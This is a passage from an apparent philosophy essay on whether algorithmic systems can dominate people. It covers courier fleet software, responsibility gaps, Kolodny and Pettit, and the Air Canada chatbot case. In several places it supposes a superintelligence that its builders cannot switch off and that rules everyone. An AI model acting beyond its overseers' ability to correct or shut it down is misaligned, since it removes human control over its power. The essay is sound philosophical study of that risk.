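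A defender might accept this and compare the system to a minefield. The army that laid the mines may have disbanded long ago, leaving villagers who are in danger but have no master. The comparison seems right if the system applies fixed rules, much as a mine does. It is less convincing if the system detects that couriers have found a way around one of its demands and makes a new one. The defender must then rely on the claim that the system has no will.

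The view that dominators are always people has even more trouble explaining a superintelligence of the kind Sparrow describes. Its builders would have chosen to create it, but they could not switch it off and would be as exposed to its power as anyone else, so it would be odd to call them humanity's masters. If the machine could not be a dominator either, people would have no dominator, even though they could do only what the machine allowed. The view therefore works well only for software that somebody still controls.

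### The mugger in the park

If nobody in particular has to hold the power, it may not matter whether the courier's company still exists. Gädeke argues for a view like this, starting with the example of a mugger who pulls a gun on someone walking in a park.

Pettit thinks a mugger dominates his victim. Gädeke asks when this domination begins. If it begins only when the mugger points his gun, domination requires interference, which republicans deny. If being able to shoot is enough, he already dominates everyone within range, including a man sunbathing on the grass who has not seen him. Pettit would count only the people the mugger has noticed, but Gädeke thinks this does not solve the problem.

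Gädeke's solution is to look at the society around the park. If it tolerates men who rob women, the mugger dominates the women he has noticed. He does not dominate the men, although he could shoot them just as easily, because he would be punished for it. If the society protects everyone equally and the police simply haven't caught him, he dominates nobody. She would call his power over visitors opportunistic, because it depends on favourable circumstances, such as nobody being around to stop him. A dominator's power is robust because laws or customs support it, so it doesn't vanish when someone else turns up.

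The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with a mugger who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slave-owner. For a few minutes he can do what he likes to the old man. But the law treats the mugger as property and protects the slave-owner, so it is more plausible that the mugger is the one who is dominated.

Some republicans will still find Gädeke's conclusion hard to accept, because a man held at gunpoint by a mugger depends entirely on the mugger's will. He may not care whether the police will arrest the mugger afterwards. Gädeke can agree that the victim is in terrible danger, but she denies that the mugger has the kind of lasting superiority over him that a slave-owner has over a slave.

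Gädeke also describes what she calls systemic domination, which needs no particular dominator. In a sexist society, a woman might live in a women's community, work for a women's helpline and have nothing to do with men. No individual man would have power over her, but she would still live among people who follow sexist norms and give her no say in them. Countless "peripheral agents" keep the system going by their everyday behaviour, though none of them individually dominates the woman. Gädeke does not think that the system has a power separate from the people in it.

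Sparks and Jayaram concede that republicans would have no special reason to favour automation if Gädeke were right. A program that applied the rules of a caste system without prejudice or favouritism would still leave the lower castes in the same position. So they add an argument about social equality. The philosopher Niko Kolodny points out that laws inherited from the dead do not make anyone socially inferior to the dead, because the living have no continuing relations with them. Sparks and Jayaram think the same is true of automated systems. That may well be right, but the lower castes would still be socially inferior to living members of the higher castes.

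Gädeke's distinction between robust and opportunistic power can also apply to software. A criminal's program that broke into the courier company's network and suspended accounts until an engineer deleted it would have opportunistic power, like the uncaught mugger. The fleet system might run on identical code, but its power over the courier is robust because the company has given it a manager's job, staff treat its suspensions as valid, and the law offers her no remedy. Gädeke might still not call the system a dominator, because she treats status and domination as matters of social practice between humans. She leaves aside the possibility of a deity or an alien so powerful that it needs no support from anyone's customs, so her account does not settle what to say about a superintelligence.

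### Slavery without masters, and the market

Rafeeq Hasan goes further in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021). He calls the usual republican account "dyadic" because it explains domination as a relation between two parties. He argues instead that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that individuals as such never dominate anyone.

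Hasan points to people who have no master but cannot escape conditions in which someone could enslave them at any time. He also objects that if laws and customs merely help dominators, then a slave-owner is essentially the same as a bandit in an alley, since both have uncontrolled power over someone's choices, whether they use the law or a gun to get their way.

By contrast, Frank Lovett imagines an island where a few masters own many slaves, and one day the masters repent and leave. The former slaves may still be hungry, but Lovett thinks they no longer suffer domination, because nobody is left to dominate them.

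Lovett's conclusion seems right if slavery ends when the masters leave. But if slavery remains legal, and any visitor to the island may claim whomever he finds there, Hasan's argument suggests that the islanders are still unfree. They do have reason to watch for ships, but until one arrives, they do not have to study anyone's temper or ask anyone's permission. The danger of getting a master is a good reason to abolish the law, but it is not quite the same as having a master.

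William Clare Roberts finds an account of domination by markets in the work of Karl Marx. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a slave's judgement about what to do counts for little because he depends on his master's will, and market forces have a similar effect on producers. Whatever they think best to make, they have to make what is most profitable or lose their business to someone who does. They also cannot contest this, because offering something better or cheaper only reinforces the market.

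This could happen even to couriers who own their company. Muldoon and Raekstad discuss the socialist Rosa Luxemburg's worry that competition forces the members of a co-operative to treat themselves as a capitalist employer would. Suppose a rival firm delivers in twenty minutes, so the members vote to set their own app to the same time, although they all hate working at that pace. No boss imposed it, and they can change it whenever they like, but they may lose their customers if they do. Roberts's reading of Marx explains why they might still feel they are not in charge.

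It is hard to say why this is domination rather than bad luck. Markets, unlike the weather, result from human activity, but so do traffic jams, and a traffic jam does not dominate the drivers stuck in it, even though they cannot negotiate with it. Roberts might reply that a jam only delays people, whereas a market determines what they can do with their working lives. That shows how much a market can harm people's freedom, but a long drought can also determine what a farmer can do with his working life, and most republicans would not say that the drought dominates the farmer.

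### Whether structures dominate or only help

As Gädeke reports, Pettit accepts that husbands and employers usually have dominating power because of marriage law or workplace law. But he thinks such structures only "facilitate" domination and do not themselves dominate anyone. On this account, the woman who avoids all men runs a risk of domination but does not yet suffer it. Blunt draws a similar distinction between the sources of domination, such as laws and ideologies, and the sites where it takes place.

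This reply deals well with the courier's case. The law may allow her company to treat her as an independent contractor with few rights, and she may have no other job to go to. Both facts help explain why the company has so much power over her, but it is still the company that has it. Muldoon and Raekstad likewise accept Gädeke's point that laws and norms help make a boss powerful, but they still identify the owners and managers as the dominators.

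This view has more trouble with someone looking for work. Nineteenth-century labour republicans argued that people without land or tools have to work for some employer, even if no particular employer can make them. Before such a worker signs a contract, she has no boss, yet she is not free to go without one. If she is certain to end up under somebody, saying that she is only at risk of domination seems too weak. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, thinks that radical republicans have not made this claim precise enough, because it remains unclear what "no reasonable alternative" means and why exposure to possible interference matters.

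Pettit's supporters can answer that the labour market is bad for her freedom largely because it leaves her subject to employers with uncontrolled power. If every employer in the country were answerable to its workers, she would still have to find a job with one of them, but this would be far less objectionable. This answer explains her complaint without treating the market as a dominator, although it may not satisfy someone who thinks that having to sell one's labour is already a kind of servitude.

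Even if Gädeke is right about systemic domination, we still need to know what a dominator must be like. She keeps interpersonal domination alongside the systemic kind, and in *Who Should Fight Domination?* (2021) she lists dominators separately from peripheral agents. She identifies which positions in a society carry dominating power, but she doesn't specify what can occupy them. A human manager who decides on suspensions occupies such a position, but if a learning system takes over his job, it is still an open question whether the system becomes a dominator too.

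Hasan's view seems to avoid the question, because if individuals never dominate anyone, there is no need to say what a dominator must be like. The courier could complain that labour law leaves her unprotected. Her complaint would be the same whether a manager, a fixed rule or a learning system might suspend her, so nobody would have to find out what goes on inside the system.

However, most republicans see an important difference between a published rule about late deliveries and a manager who can suspend anyone she dislikes, even if the same labour law permits both. A follower of Hasan could explain the difference by counting the company's own arrangements as part of the structure and saying that an arrangement dominates workers more when it leaves their jobs to someone's will. But he would then have to decide whether leaving their jobs to a learning system counts as leaving them to someone's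 will.

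## What makes domination wrong, and what that requires of the dominator

To know whether it matters that the courier's job depends on a will rather than on a rule or a lottery, we need to know why domination is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists assume that domination is unjust more often than they explain why, probably because their usual examples, such as slavery, are so obviously unjust.

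The kindly owner's slave has several complaints. He can't rely on keeping his comforts, because she may withdraw them tomorrow. He acts only with her permission. He also ranks below her, and everyone who meets them knows it. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", so we cannot tell from these examples which complaint matters most. A machine could give the courier grounds for one of these complaints without the others.

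### Insecurity

On one account, domination is wrong because it makes people's choices insecure. The courier cannot sensibly sign a two-year lease when she may lose her income next week. The wrong depends on how likely the loss is, how bad it would be and how much warning she would get, so the source of the threat does not need a mind. A weekly lottery, or a fixed rule that relies on a faulty clock, could wrong her as much as a spiteful manager.

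This account has odd implications in some cases. Suppose that each year there is a one in a thousand chance that a good-natured manager will suspend the courier, and a one in ten chance that a flood will close the depot for good. If only insecurity matters, the flood threatens her freedom far more than the manager does. Republicans would disagree, and Pettit explains why by separating two reasons for concern. One is the probability of interference, which applies to floods as well as masters. The other is that somebody has power over the person, however unlikely they are to use it.

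A defender of the insecurity account could count only threats that come from other agents. Kolodny thinks republicans are partly worried about such threats, and that no reform could satisfy them, because anyone would suffer encroachment if every other will, including corporate and artificial ones, were set on encroaching. Pettit answers, much as he and List answered the worry about coalitions, that a group that might form does not yet have power over anyone. Borrowing an example from Lovett, he says that drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but cannot jointly attack cyclists, because they have no shared plan for doing so.

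The same distinction applies to machines. The fleet system can already suspend the courier, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence like the one Sparrow fears. Such a system may come to dominate people, but it does not dominate them now, and they should worry about it in proportion to how likely that is.

However, a defender of the insecurity account who counts only risks from agents has to explain why a one-in-ten risk from an agent is worse than the same risk from a river. The obvious explanations are that the person at risk depends on the agent's will or that the agent ranks above her, and neither is about insecurity.

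### Dependence on a will

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire workers for speaking out for or against the government, but lets them say what they like at election time. Like the kindly owner's slave, they have latitude but not liberty, because the employer still decides whether they may speak freely.

Pettit adds that domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects "basic liberties", the choices that matter for flourishing in a particular society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. The courier's choice to work surely qualifies. A chess program that could refuse someone a rematch would also have final control over whether they play it again, but it would be unreasonable to call that tyranny. The cases differ in how much the person has at stake, and making the program cleverer or more sensitive would not change that.

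The dependence account requires a dominator to have a will that could choose either way. Pettit's 2026 paper adds that domination must have "a subjective character" on the dominator's side, but he means only that the dominator must be aware of its power. A machine can have that information, so this condition does not require consciousness.

Pettit argues that wills other than those of individual people can dominate, but his examples are a state, a local council and a team of life-savers, all of which consist of people. He does not discuss machines in the paper, so he has not said that the fleet system could dominate the courier. But he would need a further reason to deny it, because he defines an agent by what a system can reliably do rather than what it is made of.

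The account is harder to defend when the system's will is indifferent to the courier, because it is not obvious why depending on such a system is worse than depending on a lottery. The best answer is that she can ignore a lottery when making decisions, whereas under the fleet system she has to consider its will before her own. She has this complaint whether or not the system feels anything or deserves blame. Someone who thinks this leaves out the insult of having a master is probably thinking about rank.

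### Kolodny on inferiority

Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people's real objection is to rank. Wilson (2024) sets out the argument in a review with the same title. Philosophers usually rely on two sorts of claim: claims to improvement, which require others to make one's situation better, and claims against invasion, mainly of one's body and property. Kolodny imagines an ideal state that satisfies every claim to improvement and uses force only in justified defence. People would still want to know what entitles it to rule them, and neither sort of claim explains why. Kolodny's explanation is that the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people", and so it places some people above others.

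One person can rank below another in power, authority or regard (such as respect and courtesy). Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, gives an example in which only regard differs. A state announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting White people than for assaulting Black people, but both sets of punishments deter equally well. Nobody is less safe than anyone else and nobody gains power, but the law still treats Black people as inferior. Neither insecurity nor dependence on a will can explain why such a law is wrong.

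Many inequalities are harmless. Flight attendants, for example, give passengers orders, but only for the length of a flight (Icardi 2025, *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*). Kolodny calls such limits "tempering factors", which also include being able to leave the relationship and being equals in some other part of life. The courier has few of these, since she has no comparable job to go to.

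Kolodny concludes that the republican idea of domination is an "unstable amalgam" of worries about invasion and hierarchy. He thinks Gädeke, who ties domination to status, is really describing hierarchy. If Kolodny is right, people who feel that a dominator must be more than a functional will may be drawing on the worry about hierarchy.

### Ranking below a machine

Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to each other. According to Pettit, he thinks it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. Kolodny also says it makes little sense to compare people with an "artificial person". He seems to have companies and states in mind, but his reasoning also appears to apply to software. Sparks and Jayaram cite his 2019 paper, *Being under the Power of Others*, when they say that automated systems cannot be anyone's social superiors.

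Kolodny's view still allows that a machine could dominate people. He writes in his 2025 paper that domination makes little sense unless one can identify "some person, group, or thing that dominates", and a machine could be such a thing. His view implies only that people's main objection to being under someone's power would not apply to being under a machine's.

An invented example supports him. In one town, the temple cows eat before the poor do, and anyone who blocks a cow's path is fined. The poor have a serious complaint against their neighbours, who care more about cattle than about them. Their complaint is hardly that the cows rank above them. If a city made pedestrians stand aside for delivery robots, the pedestrians could make much the same complaint about the council.

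Software can also put some people below others without ranking above anyone itself. Kolodny imagines a society in which many drivers pick up White hitchhikers and nobody picks up Black ones. A driver who passes a hitchhiker does not interfere with anyone's choice, but White people can travel in a way that Black people cannot. A ride-hailing app that sent no cars to one district would have a similar effect, and its lack of a will would not reduce the residents' disadvantage.

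So the fleet system may leave the courier inferior to other people, even if she is not inferior to the system. Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, considers whether governments could answer Kolodny's complaint by letting algorithms decide matters such as who gets parole and where the police patrol. She thinks algorithms would ideally make decisions more predictable and less discriminatory, but the people who deploy them would keep their power over everyone else. The software would only limit how they could use that power. On this view, if a learning system replaces the courier's manager, she has one fewer superior, but the company's owners are still her superiors.

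Kolodny's account has the surprising implication that a superintelligence would be hard to fault if it ruled everyone, including the people who built it, and treated them all alike. Nobody would rank below anyone else because of its rule. Sparks and Jayaram report that Kolodny even sees some reason to prefer procedures like lotteries, in which people are equal because none of them has any influence, since an interest group cannot capture such a procedure.

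Kolodny could answer that people would still have claims against invasion by the machine. Pettit says he also accepts that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable, though less obviously so than inferiority. But suppose everybody knows that the machine will never invade anyone's life. Someone who thinks people have still lost something, because they live as they do only with its permission, is objecting to dependence, while someone who thinks they have lost nothing should probably side with Kolodny. It is hard to know how much weight to give either reaction, since nobody can easily imagine being that sure what something so powerful will do.

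### Machines that could be equals

The restriction to natural individuals may not hold for every machine. Perhaps it makes no sense to rank a person below a state because the two cannot be equals. That reason would not apply to a machine that could be a citizen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could have the moral powers of a full member of society without any experiences. If such a system could be people's equal, it could presumably also be their superior, for instance if the law gave it two votes and everyone else one.

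The inferiority account would then require a dominator to be something that could have been its victim's equal. Such a being needs more than a functional will, but it need not be morally responsible. A baby prince already ranks above his nurse, although he is not fit to be held responsible for anything. Being a person seems to be enough, but it is hard to say which machines, if any, would count as persons. If only conscious beings can be persons, the inferiority account supports the consciousness view better than the claim that desires have to be felt does.

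### Whether goodwill is enough

Pettit objects that inferiority, as Kolodny describes it, is too easy to remedy. As Pettit reads him, unequal power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses the power, the stronger party endorses it (for example, by accepting gifts from someone trying to placate them), or the weaker party submits out of fear or gratitude.

Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over Nora. Pettit says Torvald would solve the problem of subordination if he had complete goodwill towards her and perhaps even regretted his power, although he would still dominate her. Nora could also solve it by refusing to submit. Pettit thinks this has the unwelcome result that people in her position may have only themselves to blame for their inferiority.

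Pettit's discussion of Torvald seems too quick. Nora might well be grateful to Torvald for not using his power, and by Pettit's own summary her gratitude would be enough to subordinate her. But Pettit is right that the two complaints call for different remedies. Suppose engineers designed a machine that counted as a person, and made sure it would never use its power over people or take any satisfaction in that power. This would mostly meet Kolodny's complaint, as long as people did not cringe before the machine or thank it for its restraint. A republican would still ask who could stop the machine if it changed.

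### The eyeball test

No law can protect people from every possible interference, so republicans need to say how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, under which people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Luck applied this test to God.

The test concerns people's reasons, not their feelings. A timid woman with full legal protection passes it even if her neighbours frighten her. A slave who is defiant and unafraid of his owner still fails. Someone who flatters a rich acquaintance to win her affection also passes, because he is not responding to a power to interfere.

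Sparks and Jayaram think that automation does well on this test, but whether it does depends on what the system measures. Suppose the fleet system reads the couriers' messages and gives worse trips to those who sound resentful. Its power over a courier then gives her good reason to reply "happy to help!" when it sends her across town at midnight. She therefore fails the test as clearly as a servant who has to smile.

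The idea of relating as equals applies less well to machines. Passing Pettit's test is supposed to let people deal with each other on equal terms, but few people want to be on equal terms with a dispatch program. The test also cannot be used to identify dominators, because people who live beside a river may have good reason to fear it even though it does not dominate them. Pettit uses the test to decide how much security people need against agents that have power over them, and it can be used the same way for machines.

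However, machines may need stricter controls than humans do to avoid dominating people. Pettit thinks the law does not have to restrain every power, because social norms, or just the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, may keep a rich person from misusing some of them. Social disapproval won't restrain the fleet system unless its makers have given it something that works like a concern for its reputation. Without that, the law or its engineers will have to restrain it.

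### What experiments on people can show

Researchers have also studied how people react to machines that treat others badly. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo reports experiments that randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge the actions of either machines or humans in scenarios about matters such as algorithmic bias, privacy and job loss. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the two groups' average reactions would be evidence that people care about who or what acted, and not only about what happened.

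The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and his colleagues found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. This is consistent with the view that the wrong lies in one person treating another as inferior. But people may also think the two cases equally wrong and have no one to be angry with when an algorithm discriminates. Outrage is usually directed at a culprit, so it is a poor measure of how badly off the victim is. Discrimination is also an act, whereas the kindly slave-owner has power he has not yet used. People might be calm about a biased algorithm and still hate a program having unchecked power to dismiss them.

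The economists Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel have come closer to the question by studying whether people value the right to make a decision partly because it keeps others from interfering. People who will pay to keep a decision that someone else would make just as well care about more than the result. But their willingness to pay would not show whether they mind interference because it comes from a will, because it comes from a person, or only because they dislike uncertainty.

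An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the risk the same and changing its source. Suppose every participant receives ten pounds and learns that there is a 5 per cent chance of losing it. For some, another participant decides whether they lose it. For others, a learning program with its own goal or a random draw decides. The researchers then ask how much each participant would pay to remove the threat. People who mind only insecurity should offer the same amount in every case. People who mind depending on a will should offer more to escape another participant's control or the program's than to escape the draw. People who mind ranking below another person should offer extra only to escape another participant's control.

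Even a clear result would show what people mind, which may not be what wrongs them. Many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery, and couriers may get used to algorithms as earlier workers got used to factory whistles. Pettit could accept almost any result, because he thinks people can be dominated without noticing it. The result would matter more for Kolodny's account, on which fear of the powerful and gratitude for their restraint help to make a person subordinate. If people felt neither towards machines, this would be evidence that machines do not subordinate them.

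## Responsibility gaps and power that no one answers for

People may feel little outrage at a biased algorithm because they have no one to be angry with. Some philosophers think this can be the right reaction, because learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. They call this a responsibility gap. If such gaps exist, some people may live under a power that nobody answers for, and anyone who thinks a dominator must be responsible has to say whether those people are dominated.

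### Harm that nobody could foresee

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns while people are using it changes the rules by which it acts.
3. So its maker and its operator often cannot predict or prevent a particular action.
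4. So it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for that action.

Matthias defines control as knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely and having alternatives. For ordinary machines, this makes it clear who is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no reason to expect an explosion.

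Matthias contrasts the candle with office-tower lifts that learn where to wait. If a conference is held on the thirty-fourth floor, idle lifts should start waiting there and stop when it ends. They learn this by trial and error with passengers on board, so they have to make some mistakes to improve. Suppose they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. No operator sent the lift elsewhere. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait.

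Human supervision would not always help. A group of lifts may make decisions too quickly for a person to check, and a navigation computer may have more information than the driver. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If one were available to check its diagnoses, the clinic would not need the program. He thinks modern societies will not give up such machines, so they must either blame people unfairly or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

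Parts of this account are out of date. Matthias wrote that nobody could look at the information inside a neural network, but researchers can now find some of it, such as the representations of places and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark reported. However, the third step is only that people cannot foresee particular actions. An engineer who knows where a network represents Paris may still be unable to foresee what the network will do next.

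### Why not blame the machine?

Matthias attributes the mistakes of learning machines to the machines themselves, but he mostly asks which humans are responsible. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) also considers the machine's own responsibility. Sparrow, who later argued that a friendly superintelligence would still be our master, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be guilty of a war crime.

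Sparrow doubts that the programmers are responsible if they warned the army that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets. Blaming them for choices it made by itself would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not order the attack and could not control the aircraft's choice of target. Sparrow also thinks that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer. Taking the aircraft apart would therefore not punish it if it felt nothing.

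He concludes that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for its deaths. He compares the aircraft to child soldiers, who may act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be responsible. The six-year-old king is in a similar position.

Sparrow's requirement seems too strong if companies can be responsible, since a company can pay a fine without feeling anything. He could answer that a company has members who mind losing the money, whereas the aircraft has none.

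Courtenage gives a reason for excusing machines that does not depend on suffering. If someone secretly manipulates a person into wanting something, the person is not responsible for acting on that desire. Courtenage thinks machines are in much the same position, because their designers determine the beliefs and desires on which they act. He does not excuse companies, even though their founders design them, because a company's decisions draw on the free choices of its members. He allows that a machine might be responsible if its designers had specified very little about it.

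Courtenage argues that the machine isn't responsible because its designers influence it so much, whereas Matthias argues that the designers aren't responsible because they have too little influence over what it does. Both could be right about the fleet system. Its designers gave it the goal of fast deliveries but didn't foresee it learning that couriers accept more long trips after a few suspensions. If both are right, there is a responsibility gap only when the designers don't control the machine's particular decisions and the machine isn't independent enough to be responsible for them.

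### Doubts about the gap

There have always been harms that are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth steering a Mars vehicle with a twenty-minute signal delay, who loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. It is not obvious why a harm caused by a learning machine should be more worrying.

Peter Königs raises a similar doubt in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022). He thinks people who worry about these gaps need to say more about when they occur and why they would be bad. In *AI responsibility gap* (2025), Huzeyfe Demirtas accepts that gaps exist but argues that older technologies raised the same concern and that the gaps are no reason to avoid AI. For example, if an insurance fund compensates a courier for a mistaken suspension, she may not care whether anyone also deserves blame.

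Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to include new kinds of machine. His view has some merit, since people can already ask some systems for explanations and correct them when they go wrong. But people also stop relying on a smoke alarm that keeps going off for no reason, and that is hardly holding it responsible. Sparrow would ask how the fleet system differs from the alarm.

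In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp reply that some of the harm machines cause is blameless, so no blame is missing. For the rest, they argue, someone deserves indirect blame, such as the designers who built an excessively risky machine or the regulators who allowed it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real danger is a control gap, which exists when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep its risks acceptable.

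This seems right about most harm. If the fleet system wrongly suspends one courier in ten, the company should not be using it, even if nobody could tell which courier would be next. If the system makes one such mistake in a million decisions after years of careful testing, the suspended courier may just be unlucky.

People can also be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. The cancer program's designers made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a tumour. A healthy patient who has spent a month believing she is dying can ask them to justify that decision, and they have a good answer. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible. But on Miller's view of unfreedom, being responsible for an obstacle means only that someone can be asked to justify it, and the programmer can be asked.

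None of this shows that the couriers are free. A fleet system with excellent control over its own behaviour would close the control gap, but the couriers might still have no control over the system. They would then be like the kindly owner's slave, who is unlikely to come to harm but is still unfree.

### Three claims that conflict

The following claims are all fairly plausible:

(A) A person is dominated only by an agent whom others can hold responsible for how it uses its power.

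(B) Some AI systems hold power over people, and nobody can hold any person, organisation or machine responsible for how that power is used.

(C) The people under those systems are dominated.

(A), (B) and (C) cannot all be true if (C) means that the systems' power dominates these people, whether or not someone else, such as a landlord, also does. According to (A), this power dominates them only if someone can be held responsible for its use, and according to (B), no one can.

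Someone who accepts (A) and (B) has to deny (C) and say that the people under these systems face a hazard rather than domination. Suppose a manager who can suspend the courier at will dominates her, and the company then replaces him with a system so unpredictable that nobody can fairly answer for its decisions. If (C) is false, the company has ended her domination by making sure nobody can be held responsible, which is an odd result.

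A defender can say that the company has wronged the worker in some other way, perhaps by exposing her to a reckless risk. This would justify regulating the system and might protect her just as well in practice. But the complaint would have to apply even if the system were very reliable and had never suspended anyone, and the defender would have to explain why the worker should not need to please the system to keep her job. Such a complaint would be hard to distinguish from a complaint of domination.

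Denying (A) is easier, at least for anyone who thinks that the six-year-old king dominates his nurse. The permissive view denies it, and so does the consciousness view, unless it ties consciousness to responsibility. Sparrow may also have to deny (A). If machines that cannot suffer cannot be responsible, and a superintelligence that cannot suffer could still be our master, then a master need not be responsible.

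A defender of (A) could weaken it to say that a dominator must be fit to be held responsible in general, even if nobody can hold it responsible for each use of its power. All three claims could then be true of the courier. Her company is the dominator and can answer for its own conduct, although neither it nor anyone else is responsible for particular suspensions. But this works only while the company exists and has power over the system, so it does not help with the servers that keep running after the company collapses, or with a superintelligence that its makers cannot switch off.

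### Maas on missing accountability

According to (A), a lack of responsibility prevents domination. In *Machine learning and power relations*, Maas (2022) argues almost the opposite, that a lack of accountability for a power helps make it dominating.

Maas takes domination to require power that is both superior and unaccountable. Maas explains superior power with an idea from Cristiano Castelfranchi. If a person needs someone else to do something before she can get what she wants, the other party has power over her. For example, a woman who wants a bank loan depends on the bank to approve it. If the bank relies on a learning program, she also depends, less directly, on the developers whose decisions shaped the program.

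The power is unaccountable because the program learns and is hard to interpret. It might refuse an applicant a loan because most earlier applicants from her postcode did not get one, and then treat that decision as further evidence against the postcode. She may be unable to find out why it refused her or who is responsible. Maas cites Matthias on this point and concludes that there is a "potential for domination" by the developers and the bank, through the program.

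Maas speaks of a potential because domination comes in degrees. The applicant is less dominated if she can try other banks, or if she wants spare cash rather than money to house her family. Maas adds that there is at least some legal accountability if the bank makes one person responsible for everything the program does.

That last example shows that accountability can mean having someone to blame for a decision or having someone who can reverse it. Suppose one bank appoints a director to take the blame for every wrongful refusal. He apologises and pays compensation, but neither he nor anyone else can reverse a refusal. A second bank has nobody to blame when its program wrongly refuses a loan, but an independent panel can overrule the program and approve the loan. The first bank has filled the responsibility gap, but the second bank's customers are freer because they can get a refusal overturned.

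The lack of a culprit therefore makes power dominating only when people need a culprit to challenge a decision, for instance because a court will help them only if they can prove that somebody was at fault. This may be common, and Maas is right to worry about it. Yet the remedies Maas proposes could work without a culprit. One is for outsiders to audit the system, since a company's checks on itself leave the power with the company. Another is to involve the people affected by a system during its design, so that they can contest decisions before it goes into use.

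Maas also says that legal liability is not enough, because people want to hold the right person morally responsible. That is reasonable, but an applicant can control the bank's power over her without holding the right person morally responsible, just as a citizen can overturn an unjust law without finding out who drafted it.

If Maas is right, (A) is false as it stands. The dominators in the loan example are developers and banks, which can generally answer for what they do, but their power is worse because nobody can hold them responsible for what the program does with it.

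### Responsibility before any harm

Arguments about responsibility gaps usually start with harm that has already happened, such as the missed meeting or the bombed soldiers. Domination exists before any harm. If the fleet system has never suspended anyone, nobody has a suspension to answer for, but the couriers still depend on the system.

The company may be responsible for putting them in this position even if it could not have foreseen any particular suspension. It only had to know that the system could suspend people and that nobody would be able to check it. Being unable to predict the system's decisions may excuse the company for a strange one, but it does not excuse the company for giving the system this power, because the company knew from the start that it could not predict them.

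Matthias comes close to this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer of the lifts might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning about their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, and it is separate from the question of who made the executive miss her meeting. But it matters much more for domination, because the complaint there is about having to live under the power in the first place.

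Suppose a king sends a governor to a distant province and lets him rule it as he pleases. The king is already responsible for giving its people a master before the governor arrives. If the governor later burns down a village, people can argue about whether the king shares the blame. In the same way, the developer of a machine can be responsible for creating a dominator without being responsible for everything it does.

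This is not enough to defend (A), which requires an agent who can answer for how the power is used. The king might die on the day the governor arrives, and the governor might be as deluded as the king who jails his cooks. The villagers would then know that the dead king was to blame for their having a master, but he would not be the one giving them orders.

It also does not always identify somebody to blame. A programmer who publishes free software for sorting parcels may have no idea that a company will use it to dismiss staff. Power can also build up without anyone deciding to create it. Suppose officials at first check all of a program's recommendations about housing benefit, then check only the unusual ones, and after ten years approve them all without reading them. The program's output now determines who gets the benefit, although no minister or manager gave it that authority. Each official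 may be slightly to blame for the habit, but it is hard to say that any of them put the program in charge. A department that never noticed the change could still be negligent, so even this is only a possible example of (B).

### Air Canada's chatbot

Organisations sometimes try to avoid responsibility for their software. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within ninety days. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

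Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Air Canada had to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

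The case shows that a claim that nobody at a company is responsible can be false, but it does not show that the law will always find someone responsible. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A company that had taken reasonable care might have won. Many legal systems can also make a company pay without proof of fault, but in those cases having to pay does not show that the company is morally responsible for what happened.

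The chatbot misrepresented one of Moffatt's options, which is interference if someone does it more or less intentionally, but there is no reason to think anyone did so here. The chatbot also had no continuing power over him, and he could take the airline to a tribunal, so it is hard to see the case as domination.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

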